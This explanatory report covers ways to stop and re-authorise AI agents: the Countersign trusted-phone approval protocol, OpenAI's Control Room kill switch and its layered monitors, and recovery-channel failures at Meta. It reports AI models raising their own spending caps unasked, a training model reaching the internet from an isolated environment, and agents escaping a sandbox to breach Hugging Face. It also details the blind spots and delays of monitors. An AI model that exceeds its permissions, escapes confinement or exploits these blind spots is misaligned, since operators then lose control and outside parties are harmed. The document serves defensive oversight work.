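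Another company, Proof, claims to be the first to have identity verification and signed transaction authorisation for agents in production, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026). iProov has published an experimental specification for proving that a human approved a specific action before an agent performs it. Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* describes a partial implementation and an invitation for others to test the approach.

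Most of these efforts help a service decide whether to trust an agent, or help an agent get a user's approval. The phone-approval protocol that Envoy uses, for example, begins with a request from the agent's side, and Kasselman and colleagues note that it isn't well suited to confirmation in the middle of a task. An operator's emergency order, however, has to work even if the agent never asks for anything.

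The draft comes closer to an emergency stop when it uses shared security signals, which can notify services that a session is no longer valid. A service that receives one must enforce the change without undue delay and stop relying on old approvals. This could remove an agent's authority without its cooperation, but subscribing to the signals is optional, and the draft defines no new protocol for signed stop or restart orders. For now, an operator who wants such orders has to build them from existing parts.

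## Approval through a separate trusted device: the Countersign design

An operator can keep an agent from getting orders signed on the operator's own computer by moving the key, the screen and the approve button to a separate device the agent cannot control. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) worked out which devices are good enough for this and built Countersign, a phone app that meets their conditions. The title stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning an action needs a person's approval and the agent cannot remove that person from the process.

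In the researchers' experiment with a commercial cryptocurrency wallet, nine of ten AI models raised their own spending cap without the owner's approval in at least one run, although nobody had attacked them or asked them to raise it.

### Four parties and four kinds of channel

The formal model has four parties:

- The human approves or refuses actions.
- The platform is the computer through which the human works. The agent controls all of it, including what appears on the screen and what the keyboard sends.
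- The service receives approvals and performs the approved actions. It might be a bank's server or an enforcement point in a company's network.
- The trusted device is outside the agent's control, and can keep secrets and sign messages. The researchers call it a "trusted entity", because a bank branch where people meet in person could play the same role.

Countersign assumes that the agent controls the whole platform. This is a pessimistic assumption, since most harnesses and operating systems confine agents to some extent, but the researchers chose it because agents have escaped such limits before. A design that is secure under this assumption will still work if the sandbox fails.

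The model relies on a more optimistic assumption about the service, that it will perform exactly the action the human approved. Real software does not always do this. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent harnesses, and in four of the eight they could check for this problem, the action could change between approval and execution.

The parties communicate over channels, which differ in what the agent can do to the messages:

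| Channel | Can the agent read the messages? | Can the agent insert false ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

Anyone can read messages on an authentic channel, but only the authorized sender can write or change them. A confidential channel accepts messages from anyone and lets only the intended recipient read them. Every channel to or from the platform counts as insecure because the agent controls the platform. The agent can delay or drop messages on all four kinds of channel, including secure ones.

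### Completeness and approval-binding

An approval protocol in this model begins with enrolment, when the service obtains a public key for checking later approvals. To approve an action, the parties exchange messages until the service has a proof, which in these protocols is a digital signature. A good protocol has two properties:

1. Completeness: if everyone follows the protocol, the agent does not interfere and the human approves a message, the service ends up with a valid proof for that message.
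2. Approval-binding: whatever the agent does, it cannot produce a valid proof for a message unless the human received a request for that exact message and approved it.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A service that rejects every approval is approval-binding but useless, and one that accepts everything is complete but offers no protection. Approval binding is demanding because the agent may start any number of requests, word them in any way and run several at once. If the human approves a $50 payment to a printing company, the agent must not be able to use that approval for a $500 payment or a different recipient.

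### Why the compromised computer is not enough

The first main result, Theorem 4, is that no protocol can have both properties if there is no trusted device and everything between the human and the service passes through the platform.

To see why, compare two situations. In the first, the service requests approval of a payment, the platform faithfully displays the request, the human agrees, and the platform passes on the answer. Completeness requires the service to accept. In the second, the platform never displays the request. Instead, it follows the steps the human would have followed and sends the answer the human would have sent. The service receives the same messages in both situations, so it has to accept in both, even though the human approved nothing in the second.

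Adding more steps does not help. The platform can read any secret code the service sends the human, and it can repeat the code or answer a question in the human's place. The theorem holds even if the human can do cryptography in their head, because any key they agree on with the service has to pass through the platform.

The researchers describe the result as straightforward, and they adapted the argument from earlier work on communicating through a compromised computer. The result is useful mainly because it rules out a whole family of designs, including any in which the person approves an action only by clicking or typing on the computer the agent controls.

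The theorem assumes that the human and the service share no secret at the start. In practice they might share a password, but the agent can record it when the human types it and attach it to a different request. The proof also assumes that the agent can imitate whatever the human does at the keyboard. A test that only a person could pass would avoid the problem, but the researchers note that the tests websites use to detect bots are becoming less effective against agents.

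### The two conditions for a trusted device

Adding a trusted device makes a secure protocol possible, but only if the device has suitable channels to the human and the service. Theorem 7 says that a complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

1. Between the human and the device, either the device can show the human something the agent cannot read, or the human can send the device something the agent cannot forge.
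2. Between the device and the service, either the service can send the device something the agent cannot read, or the device can send the service something the agent cannot forge.

In the table's terms, each condition requires either a confidential or secure channel in the first direction it names, or an authentic or secure channel in the second.

If the first condition fails, the agent can answer the device in the human's place. If the second fails, the agent can run an imitation of the device, and the service will enrol the imitation's key. The service will then be checking signatures from the imitation, even if the real device is secure.

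Suppose both conditions hold because the human can send the device messages that the agent cannot forge, and the device can do the same with the service. One protocol from the paper then works as follows for a payment:

1. At enrolment, the device creates a key pair and sends the public key to the service over the authentic channel. The service stores it.
2. Later, the service sends the platform a request: "Pay $200 to Ridge Printing, request 5812."
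3. The platform displays the request to the human.
4. If the human agrees, they enter the message on the device.
5. The device signs the message and returns the signature through the platform.
6. The service verifies the signature with the stored key and makes the payment.

The agent can interfere at steps 3 and 5 because both involve the platform. If it changes the amount on the screen to $20, the human enters $20 and the device signs a message for that amount, which can't authorize a $200 payment. If the agent changes the signed message on its way back, the signature no longer matches. If it discards the signature, no payment takes place.

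A device with its own trustworthy screen can display the message and let the human approve it by pressing a button, which is less tedious than typing the whole message into the device. The screen is essential because the button press conveys only "yes", and the human needs to know what they are approving.

A device without a trustworthy button can also meet the first condition if its screen is private. It displays each message with a new random code, and the human approves the message by typing the code into the platform. The device signs only the message it issued that code for. The agent sees the code once the human has typed it, but cannot use it to approve anything else. If the agent displays a false request with an invented code, the device signs nothing because it never issued that code.

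### Which devices meet the conditions

A service on the internet cannot directly check whether a device has a trustworthy screen or who holds its key, so it needs evidence, which attestation provides. The manufacturer puts a signing key into each device, which the device uses to certify the keys it creates. The service can then check the certificate to verify that a key came from a genuine device of a known type. The researchers count a channel as authentic or confidential only if the service can verify what makes it so.

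They applied the theorem to several devices and methods, including these:

| Method | Condition 1: human and device | Condition 2: device and service | Secure if the human is honest? | Secure if the human tries to delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed code | Fails | Fails | No | No |
| Authenticator app | Fails | Fails | No | No |
| FIDO2 security key without a screen | Fails | Meets | No | No |
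| Ledger Nano X wallet, key derived from recovery phrase | Meets | Meets only for an honest human | Yes | No |
| Ledger Nano X wallet, key that cannot leave the device | Meets | Meets | Yes | Yes |
| Countersign | Meets | Meets | Yes | Yes |

An emailed code fails because an agent with inbox access can read it, and because the human types it into the platform. The service also has no device key to check. After the wallet experiment, Circle, the wallet's maker, began warning customers not to give agents unrestricted access to the inbox that receives these codes. The advice is sensible, but security then depends on every customer following it.

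An authenticator app generates six-digit codes from a secret that it shares with the service. The app never shows the action being approved, and each code works for any action until it expires. Other software on the phone may be able to read the code. The secret usually appears on the platform during setup, so the agent could generate codes without the phone.

A FIDO2 security key is a small device that plugs into a computer and signs when someone touches it. The touch is genuine, the private key cannot leave the device, and attestation lets the service verify this. But the device has no screen, so the human has to rely on the platform's description of what they are approving. The agent can display a harmless request while the device signs a harmful one. The missing screen is the problem, since the Wultra Talisman, a FIDO2 device with its own screen and keypad, meets both conditions.

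Hardware wallets such as the Ledger Nano X have a screen and buttons that software on the computer cannot operate. However, the result for Ledger describes what the hardware could do with a purpose-built app that displays each action and signs it with the right key. Ledger's existing apps do not do this.

Approval apps such as Duo Mobile, which send a request to the user's phone, come close. The researchers made favorable assumptions about details of Duo they could not inspect, and concluded that it probably meets the first condition when it requires a fingerprint or face scan. It fails the second because the service gets no evidence of where the key is. A service that trusts Duo to check this and report honestly might be adequately protected, at least on Android, but Duo's report would be its only evidence that the human approved.

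### A human who hands approval to the agent

The discussion so far has assumed an honest human, who follows the protocol and does not share the device's key. But an employee who has to confirm dozens of actions a day might avoid the work by giving the agent the means to approve them. The researchers call a protocol strong if it remains approval-binding even when the human tries to do this, and weak if it is secure only with an honest human.

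The two Ledger rows show the difference on the same hardware. Most wallet apps use keys derived from a recovery phrase, a list of words that lets the owner restore the wallet on another device. The owner has to know the phrase, so an owner who wants to delegate approvals could enter it into software that the agent controls, and the agent could then sign them without the wallet. If the wallet instead creates a key that nobody can extract, and attests to this, the owner has no phrase or key to give the agent.

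With a weak protocol, the service can't tell who approved an action, and a person who approved it can blame the agent. A strong protocol produces evidence that a person was involved, which could help a company show that it follows rules requiring human oversight. The researchers point out that the EU's AI Act requires such oversight without specifying how to prove it. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten harnesses and, by their reading, none produces an approval record that an outsider could verify.

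Even with a strong protocol, a human may approve every request without reading it, or could lend the device to a colleague unless each approval requires a biometric check. Someone could also build a machine to press the button. The researchers exclude that case, reasoning that few people would go to such trouble and that nobody could plausibly claim afterwards that the agent had done it.

Whether an operator needs the strong version depends on who has to trust the approval. A person protecting their own mailbox has little reason to deceive their own software. A hospital or bank might need evidence that its staff did not delegate their approvals.

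### Countersign on Android and iPhone

Countersign uses a phone as the trusted device, so users don't have to buy new hardware. The core of the service is about 800 lines of code, and the core of each phone app is about 150, not counting the user interface and other standard parts. The code is public, but it is a prototype.

On Android, enrolment starts when the app creates a signing key in the phone's secure hardware, which never releases the private key. The hardware produces a certificate that the service can trace back to Google. The certificate shows that the key is in secure hardware, which app created it and that each use requires a biometric check. Google's Play Integrity service separately checks that the app is the genuine version from its store and that the phone is a certified device with an unmodified system. The Countersign service enrols the key only if the certificate and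 the Play Integrity results meet all these requirements.

When an action needs approval, the app displays the message and the human confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. The hardware then signs the exact text on the screen. A tap would be weaker proof, because accessibility software can simulate taps. The biometric sensor sends its result directly to the secure hardware, so an agent cannot fake a scan through software.

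The agent might try to cover the approval screen with a false one. On Android, Countersign blocks other apps from drawing over its window, and checks at the moment of approval that the window is active and unobscured. Other software may still be able to read the screen, so the phone has no confidential channel to the human. Countersign instead meets the first condition by combining a trustworthy screen with a biometric scan, which gives the human an authentic channel to the phone.

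Apple's equivalent service, App Attest, offers less evidence:

| Property | Android | iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| The app is genuine | Google vouches for it | Apple vouches for it |
| Nobody has modified the operating system | Google vouches for it, with a new check at every approval | No evidence, so the service has to assume it |
| Each signature needs a biometric check | The hardware certificate states it | The app states it |
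| Other apps cannot cover the screen | The app blocks and checks for this | The operating system does not allow it |

The iPhone version needs two keys because the key that Apple certifies cannot require a biometric check. The app creates a second key that does require one and signs it with the first. The service therefore relies on the app's statement that the second key has this requirement. That is reasonable while the app and operating system are intact, but the service cannot tell whether the owner has jailbroken the phone (removed Apple's restrictions).

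Kodathala and colleagues also use a phone for approvals, but their design signs with a standard passkey. A passkey signs data without displaying it, so what the user sees depends on the web page that asks for the signature. Their design assumes the phone is trustworthy. Countersign also depends on the phone, but gives the service some evidence about the phone's condition.

### The loss of Android Protected Confirmation

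Countersign's greatest technical weakness is its screen. The secure hardware can verify that a scan succeeded but not what the screen showed the human, so the phone's operating system has to link the two. An attacker who controlled the operating system could display one message and have the hardware sign another.

Google had already built a solution, available from Android 9 onwards but only on phones with the necessary hardware. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes a prompt that runs in the trusted execution environment, a part of the phone isolated from Android. It was meant to give reliable confirmation even if an attacker had compromised Android's kernel.

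An app using Android Protected Confirmation first created a key that could sign only messages the user had confirmed, and the service checked the key's certificate. For each transaction, the service supplied a single-use number. The isolated environment displayed the prompt and, if the user agreed, returned a record containing the displayed text and the number for the app to sign. Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* says services should act only on the displayed text, because the user has not confirmed any additional data in the record.

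Even on phones that supported the feature, prompts might be unavailable while accessibility services were running, according to Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt*. This would be a serious problem for someone who relies on a screen reader.

The maintenance burden and low adoption appear to have ended Android Protected Confirmation. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a copy of a change to Android's source code, explains that each manufacturer had to maintain its own display code inside the isolated environment and could not share a common version. According to the same source, few app developers used the feature because Android offered other, though less secure, ways to confirm a user's intent. Ciudad's *Google baraja retirar una protección de Android para las transacciones* (2024) reported that the feature had hardly spread beyond Google's Pixel phones.

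Its formal status is less clear. A later change, OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, undid the first one as an "inadvertent partial deprecation". Google's reference page for the prompt, last updated in February 2026, does not mark it as withdrawn, but Breckenridge and colleagues treat it as deprecated. Some phones may therefore still support it, but a new approval system cannot count on it. The researchers urge phone makers to bring back an equivalent, which would let Countersign prove what was on the screen without trusting the rest of the system.

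### What the proofs leave out

The proofs are symbolic, meaning they treat cryptography as perfect, so the agent can never guess a secret or forge a signature. Real cryptography allows both with some tiny probability, and the researchers leave the harder proof that accounts for this to future work. A programming error in the app is a more likely cause of failure, and a proof about the protocol does not rule that out.

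The proofs also assume that the device is trusted, whereas Countersign relies on Google or Apple to certify the phone. If either company issued false certificates, a service could enrol an attacker's key, and new users could not enrol while the company's servers were unavailable. The evidence can also be out of date. Android checks its system when the phone starts, so even a new verdict from Google may miss a later attack. Restarting an Android phone before an important approval would shorten this gap. On an iPhone, the gap extends back to enrolment.

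The first enrolment is also vulnerable, because the service has to know whose phone it is enrolling. An agent that already controls the platform might try to enrol someone else's phone. The model assumes that the service has linked the right person to the right device. One way to ensure this is to enrol the phone before the agent gets access to the platform.

Countersign also has no procedure for lost keys. The strong version depends on the private key being unable to leave the phone, so a user who loses the phone also loses the key. The researchers expect recovery to require something like a second enrolment, with the same checks as the first. If a service let users enrol a replacement phone with an emailed code, an agent could use that process to bypass the whole design. An operator could enrol a spare phone in advance and keep it somewhere safe.

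The human can still approve requests carelessly. The formal model records only whether the human approved a message, and the researchers did not study whether people read or understand requests. An agent can make carelessness more likely by asking too often. Kodathala and colleagues could check for a limit on the number of requests within a run in seven harnesses, and none had one. The agent could also get approval for several reasonable actions and block or reorder some so that the result is harmful. Approval-binding does not prevent this, because the human did approve each action.

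Finally, the service has to support the protocol, so an operator cannot make an existing bank or email provider require Countersign just by installing it. To protect local files, the operator needs a separate service, isolated from the agent, that controls access to them.

### Using the design to restart an agent

Breckenridge and colleagues designed their protocol for approving an agent's actions, so applying it to recovery is an inference from their definitions. In recovery, the operator would be the protocol's human, the enforcement point would be its service, and a restart order would be the message that needs approval.

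Suppose the operator has stopped the mailbox agent from the earlier examples and wants to restart it with fewer permissions. The enforcement point creates a message such as "Resume mailbox-agent-7, read and label mail only, valid until 14:05, number 90417". Countersign displays this text on the operator's phone, and the operator approves it with a fingerprint. The enforcement point restarts the agent only after verifying the signature.

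If the agent still controls the operator's laptop, it can ask for a restart with permission to delete mail, but those words will appear on the phone and the operator can refuse. The message needs to include the expiry time and single-use number because the formal model does not cover replay. The same procedure could protect an order to widen the agent's permissions or give it new credentials.

The design suits these orders because losing one is fairly safe. If the agent drops the approval before it reaches the enforcement point, the agent stays stopped.

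A stop order is different because a running agent may continue if the order never arrives. The operator could sign a stop order on the phone and the enforcement point could verify it, but neither property in the paper guarantees delivery. Completeness applies only when the agent does not interfere, and the paper's threat model lets the agent drop messages on every channel. A phone with its own mobile connection would make delivery more likely, since the order would not need to pass through the laptop. To stop the agent even if the order is lost, the enforcement point has to fail closed when the operator stops renewing permission.

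## Cutting off model output: OpenAI's Control Room

On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. Its task was to work out who had written a blog post. According to the timeline in Teknófilo's *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno*, the first outside reply arrived at 9:50, and OpenAI's monitoring system raised a top-priority alert at 10:02. A reviewer acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until people stopped it manually at 12:34, about two and a half hours after the alert.

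OpenAI, quoted by NDTV, said the missing automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The company then paused some of the work in which its most capable models used tools. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider, a Russian news site.

This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. The first followed an incident in July, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced that incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

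On 9 November, OpenAI announced a system for stopping such jobs. *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

### From registration to refusal

Control Room connects three pieces of software. The workload is the code for a research job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The inference engine runs a model on the processors and returns its output. The Control Room service records which jobs may continue. ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) sets out the sequence, which comes down to six steps:

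1. Registration: before a job starts, its workload registers with Control Room. If the job involves an agent, OpenAI requires an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the job is safe enough to run.
2. Identifier: Control Room records the job and returns a unique job ID. The workload attaches this ID to every request for model output.
3. Check: before answering a request, the inference engine asks Control Room whether that job may still run. If so, the engine generates the output.
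4. Revocation: a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to stop the job, and the service marks its ID as stopped.
5. Refusal: the workload is still running and asks for more output. The engine checks again, Control Room denies permission, and the engine generates nothing.
6. Failing closed: if an engine cannot get an answer from Control Room, it refuses the request as well.

The stop is out-of-band because the model never receives the order. If Summer Yue's inbox agent had depended on an engine like this, and she could have revoked its job from her phone, the agent would soon have had no new commands to run. The engine enforces the revocation, and one revocation covers every engine and model the job uses.

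*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose to stop workloads at the inference layer because it has fewer and more uniform code paths. Many teams write the workloads and change them often, so if each workload had its own stop function, some copies would probably have bugs. The inference layer also covers every research job, however it is written, because every job needs output from a model. A sandbox has the same advantage over a command denylist.

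The protection disappears if a model runs on an engine that doesn't perform the check. OpenAI continuously searches for such engines with automated tests and agents, according to CIOL, an Indian technology publication. When OpenAI announced the system, it already failed closed for research on frontier models (the most capable ones), and OpenAI expected to extend this to the remaining research within days. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system's performance and no independent assessment showing that OpenAI has closed every way to bypass the system.

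### Why a stop can take 35 seconds

The 35 seconds run from when Control Room receives an order until the job can make no further progress. OpenAI attributes the delay to caching. After Control Room approves a job, an engine can store that approval and reuse it for a short time without checking again. If someone stops the job just after an engine has stored an approval, the engine continues until the approval expires.

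Caching reduces the number of checks. If 10,000 engines each serve one job and check its permission every 35 seconds, Control Room has to answer about 286 checks a second (10,000 / 35). If the engines checked every second, a stop would take about one second at most, but Control Room would have to answer 10,000 checks a second. These numbers are illustrative and based on the assumption that the cache accounts for the whole 35 seconds.

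If *N* engines hold permissions that last *T* seconds, a stop takes up to *T* seconds and the engines make *N* / *T* checks per second, so halving the maximum delay doubles the number of checks per second.

Many stops would be faster than the maximum. If an order arrives at a random point in an engine's 35-second cycle, a job on that engine continues for 17.5 seconds on average. A job that uses several engines continues until the last permission expires, so large jobs will usually run for close to the maximum. With *m* engines on independent cycles, the average is 35 × *m* / (*m* + 1) seconds, or 31.5 seconds for nine engines.

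The harm possible in that time depends on the job. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make about seven more calls in 35 seconds, while a job with 1,000 such agents could make about 7,000.

OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. The service could, for example, send each stop order directly to the engines, which would then discard their stored permission. Most stops would then take effect almost immediately, without adding routine checks. The permission would still need an expiry time in case an order failed to reach an engine.

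### Authority that expires unless someone renews it

Engineers often use the term "lease" for a permission that expires unless renewed. Leases help with blocked stop orders, a problem that signatures and trusted phones don't solve. An agent needs a new approval to continue after its lease expires, so blocking all messages to its enforcement point will stop it.

Control Room's cached permissions work like short leases, but they protect only the link between the engines and Control Room. If an operator's stop order never reaches Control Room, the service will keep authorizing the engines to run the job. ETV Bharat's sequence has no step where a person renews a job's authority. The operator might still be able to shut down or disconnect Control Room, but that would stop every job.

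A second, longer lease could guard against losing contact with the operator. Suppose the operator authorises the mailbox agent until 15:00 and has to sign an extension for it to work longer. If the operator's phone fails or someone blocks their orders, the agent still loses its authority at 15:00. The enforcement point must accept extensions only from the operator, because an agent that could renew its own lease could run indefinitely.

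Short leases limit the damage but cause the same fatigue as frequent approval requests. Someone who had to renew 100 jobs every ten minutes would face 600 requests an hour. A sensible length depends on how much harm the agent could do before the lease expires. The lease might be a day for an agent that only reads public web pages and a few minutes for one that can make payments.

Leases also let a failure of the controlling service stop everyone who depends on it. Slightly longer leases reduce this effect. If Control Room were unavailable for seven seconds and each engine renewed its 35-second lease only at expiry, about a fifth of the engines would need to renew during the outage. With one-second leases, all of them would. The lease length therefore affects both how well the system tolerates brief faults and how quickly it can stop a job.

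### Where the two and a half hours went

The September delay of 2.5 hours and Control Room's 35 seconds measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that OpenAI has made stopping an agent about 260 times faster. Stopping an agent involves detecting a problem, deciding to intervene and enforcing the decision. Control Room's 35 seconds cover only enforcement. In September, detection took 12 minutes, and the next 152 minutes included the failed automatic stop, the confusion about what should happen and the manual shutdown.

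OpenAI already had a time limit for such decisions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, explains that a top-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the September run should have stopped by 10:32, but it continued for another two hours.

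The failed automatic stop may have slowed the human decision. Responders who expected the software to end any serious incident could have assumed this one was less serious because the run continued. That is a guess, but it fits OpenAI's explanation. The Next Web (2026) had reported on 2 September that people were still making these decisions, and that fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases was a goal. A partly automated process can leave people unsure who should act.

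Applying Control Room's maximum delay to the September times shows how much depends on who gives the order, and when:

| Source of the stop order | Time of order | Output ends by | Time since first outside reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor, with its alert | 10:02 | 10:02:35 | About 13 minutes |
| The reviewer, on acknowledging the alert | 10:05 | 10:05:35 | About 16 minutes |
| The response teams, at their 30-minute limit | 10:32 | 10:32:35 | About 43 minutes |
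| People, when they actually ended the run | 12:34 | 12:34:35 | About 2 hours 45 minutes |

Control Room does not help in the last row. In the third row, reducing the enforcement delay from 35 seconds to zero would shorten the incident by about 1%. The largest improvement comes from letting the monitor give the order itself, which Control Room now allows. CIOL points out that OpenAI has not established that the system would have prevented the earlier incidents. Even in the first row, the model would have had access to the chatbot for almost 13 minutes.

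Detection can take longer than it did in September. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity, but the activity may begin well before the system detects it. For frontier training runs, a monitor examines the agent's work at the end of each turn and at each compaction, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A long turn could therefore delay detection. OpenAI is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes.

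### What continues after the output stops

Cutting off a model's output prevents it from choosing another action, but it doesn't reverse or interrupt what the model has already set in motion. The workload's own code also keeps running. Suppose an agent has been working with a company's database when someone revokes its job:

| What remains | Example | What would deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| A running program | A script that is copying customer records | Ending the script on the server where it runs |
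| A request not yet carried out | A deletion that the model requested just before the stop | Blocking the database tool |
| An issued credential | A database token valid for 12 hours | Cancelling the token at the database |
| A completed action | An email to a supplier | Contacting the supplier |

The script might do more harm after the stop than the model's next few decisions could have done, so the operator needs to revoke the job, end processes and cancel credentials at the same time.

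Control Room also has no authority over other companies' models. If a workload could reach an outside chatbot, as the model in September did, it might get instructions there after OpenAI's engines rejected its requests. Stopping model output therefore works best when the network also confines the workload. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes sandboxed environments as the company's safeguard for the research stage.

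The system covers OpenAI's internal research and doesn't stop ChatGPT conversations or requests from other companies that use OpenAI's models. Raj reports that OpenAI's public services run on more centralised infrastructure, which already has ways to take a model offline.

### Who can order or reverse a stop

Researchers and monitoring systems can both use Control Room to stop a job. The monitors are AI models, so the decision to stop may still depend on a model's judgement, though not that of the suspected agent. An operator should therefore be able to stop a job regardless of the monitor's output.

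Less is public about reversing a stop. OpenAI writes that Control Room can "stop or pause a job", which implies that some jobs can resume, but neither NDTV nor ETV Bharat identifies who may approve resuming a job or how they prove their identity. Allowing a stopped workload to register again under a new ID would amount to restarting it, so registration after a stop should require at least as much proof as any other restart order.

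An earlier OpenAI system gave this power to the agent's user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes safeguards for an internal model that could work alone for long periods. A monitor watched the entire session and could pause it and alert the user if the model seemed to be getting around a restriction. The user could then examine the work and let it continue if the alarm was false.

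This is convenient, since the user often knows why the agent took an unusual step. But the user also wants the task finished and may not recognise a security problem. That risk may be acceptable for minor alerts, but someone outside the project should have to approve a restart after a serious alert.

Governments may also want the power to order a stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the homeland security secretary order a model shut down after certain incidents. The Next Web reported in September that the bill was still in committee. Even with such a law, the company would need a mechanism to carry out the order.

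### Switches for companies that rent their models

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* names Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the companies that have developed kill switches or other controls for advanced AI. CrowdStrike, a security company, also advised OpenAI on its investigation of the July incident.

A business that rents a model from OpenAI or another provider cannot add a check to the provider's inference engine, but it can send the agent's traffic through a gateway, a server that forwards permitted requests and refuses the rest. If the gateway handles requests to the model, it can cut off output much as Control Room does. If it handles tool calls, it can also block an action the model requested just before the stop.

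The gateway can control only the traffic that passes through it. An agent with its own key to a payment service and a direct connection to it could bypass the gateway and make payments. The business can prevent this by keeping the key in the gateway and blocking direct connections. Control Room has a similar weakness if someone runs an engine without the check, but OpenAI owns its engines and can search for unauthorised ones. A business may find it harder to list every outside service its agents can reach.

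### Knowing when to stop

A fast switch helps only if someone notices the incident. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the July incident began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had not activated its monitors for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. It had concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training, which it considered the riskiest work, but the July incident began outside those areas.

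OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), every evaluation and every environment with tools. It also monitors all internal use of Codex and most work with somewhat less capable models. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the output it covered.

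Monitors can miss problems even when they cover all activity. After the September incident, OpenAI found related signals that its monitoring had rated as less serious than it should have. In some cases, the system had classified an attempt to make outside contact as a failure when the contact had occurred. Teknófilo also reports that another detector did not cover the affected environment, although logs of the activity existed. The alert at 10:02 was a success, but one alert is little evidence of how often the monitors miss something.

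OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system. Simple classifiers first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads what the classifiers flag, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent examines the full history, and for sensitive work another automated stage compares that history with network logs. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer.

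Because the classifiers may miss unfamiliar problems, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. This sample has a 5% chance of including any single piece of activity the classifiers missed. If they missed 14 pieces, each sampled independently, the chance of including at least one would be 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. Random sampling is therefore better at finding prolonged misbehaviour than a single destructive act.

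OpenAI tested the new monitors on a reconstruction of the July incident, and they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment. In the real incident, the breach of Hugging Face's systems came more than 30 hours after the agents first left. This is encouraging, because even a slow human decision would have left plenty of time to cut off the agents' output. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it had already studied closely, and no independent check of the result has appeared.

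False alarms make automatic stops harder to use. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day and one of them involves a serious breach. If its monitor catches 99% of breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless jobs, it will raise about ten false alarms a day, and only about 9% of its alerts will be real.

It may still be right to stop at every alert. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *D* the harm from letting a real incident continue and *c* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping has the lower expected cost when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means:

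*p* > *c* / (*c* + *D*)

If a needless stop costs $10,000 and an unchecked incident costs $1 million, the company should stop any job with more than about a 1% chance of a real incident. At 9%, it should stop the job even though the alert is probably false. Deciding when to stop is still difficult, but responders need less certainty when a stop is cheap and reversible. OpenAI's 30-minute rule similarly requires a pause unless responders can show that the alert is false.

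The calculation leaves out how repeated false alarms affect the people who receive them. If nine or ten stops a day are unnecessary, researchers may press for a less sensitive monitor or become quick to restart their jobs. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often.

Training runs are also easier than many other cases, because a needless pause mostly wastes time and computing power. If an agent is dangerous to interrupt, *c* might be as large as *D*, and the operator would then need to be more than 50% sure that something was wrong before stopping it.

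## When the recovery channel fails: two cases at Meta

An operator may decide to stop an agent and then find that the signing key is missing or the login page won't load. The operator then needs a backup way in. Two such backups have failed at Meta. In spring 2026, strangers took over Instagram accounts through an AI assistant meant for users who couldn't log in. In October 2021, an outage cut the company's engineers off from their own data centres, and the backup didn't let them in. Neither case involved stopping an AI agent, but an operator who has lost the usual controls would need the same kind of access.

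### An assistant that could reset passwords

Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) acknowledged that the company's support had not always met expectations. According to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), the owner of a valuable account could spend weeks exchanging messages with an automated ticketing system.

In March 2026, Meta began releasing an AI support assistant worldwide (Meta, 2026). It typically responded in under five seconds and could act on some requests. Meta was also opening it to users who couldn't log in, starting with some cases in the US and Canada. The company said people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts, but it planned to let the assistant handle password resets.

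According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the resulting breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May. By then, instructions were circulating on Telegram, and hackers had briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram* reported that the attackers only had to ask the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. They could then reset the password from that address.

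Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that separate, ordinary software failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. The system should have rejected an unfamiliar address, but it sent a reset link there instead.

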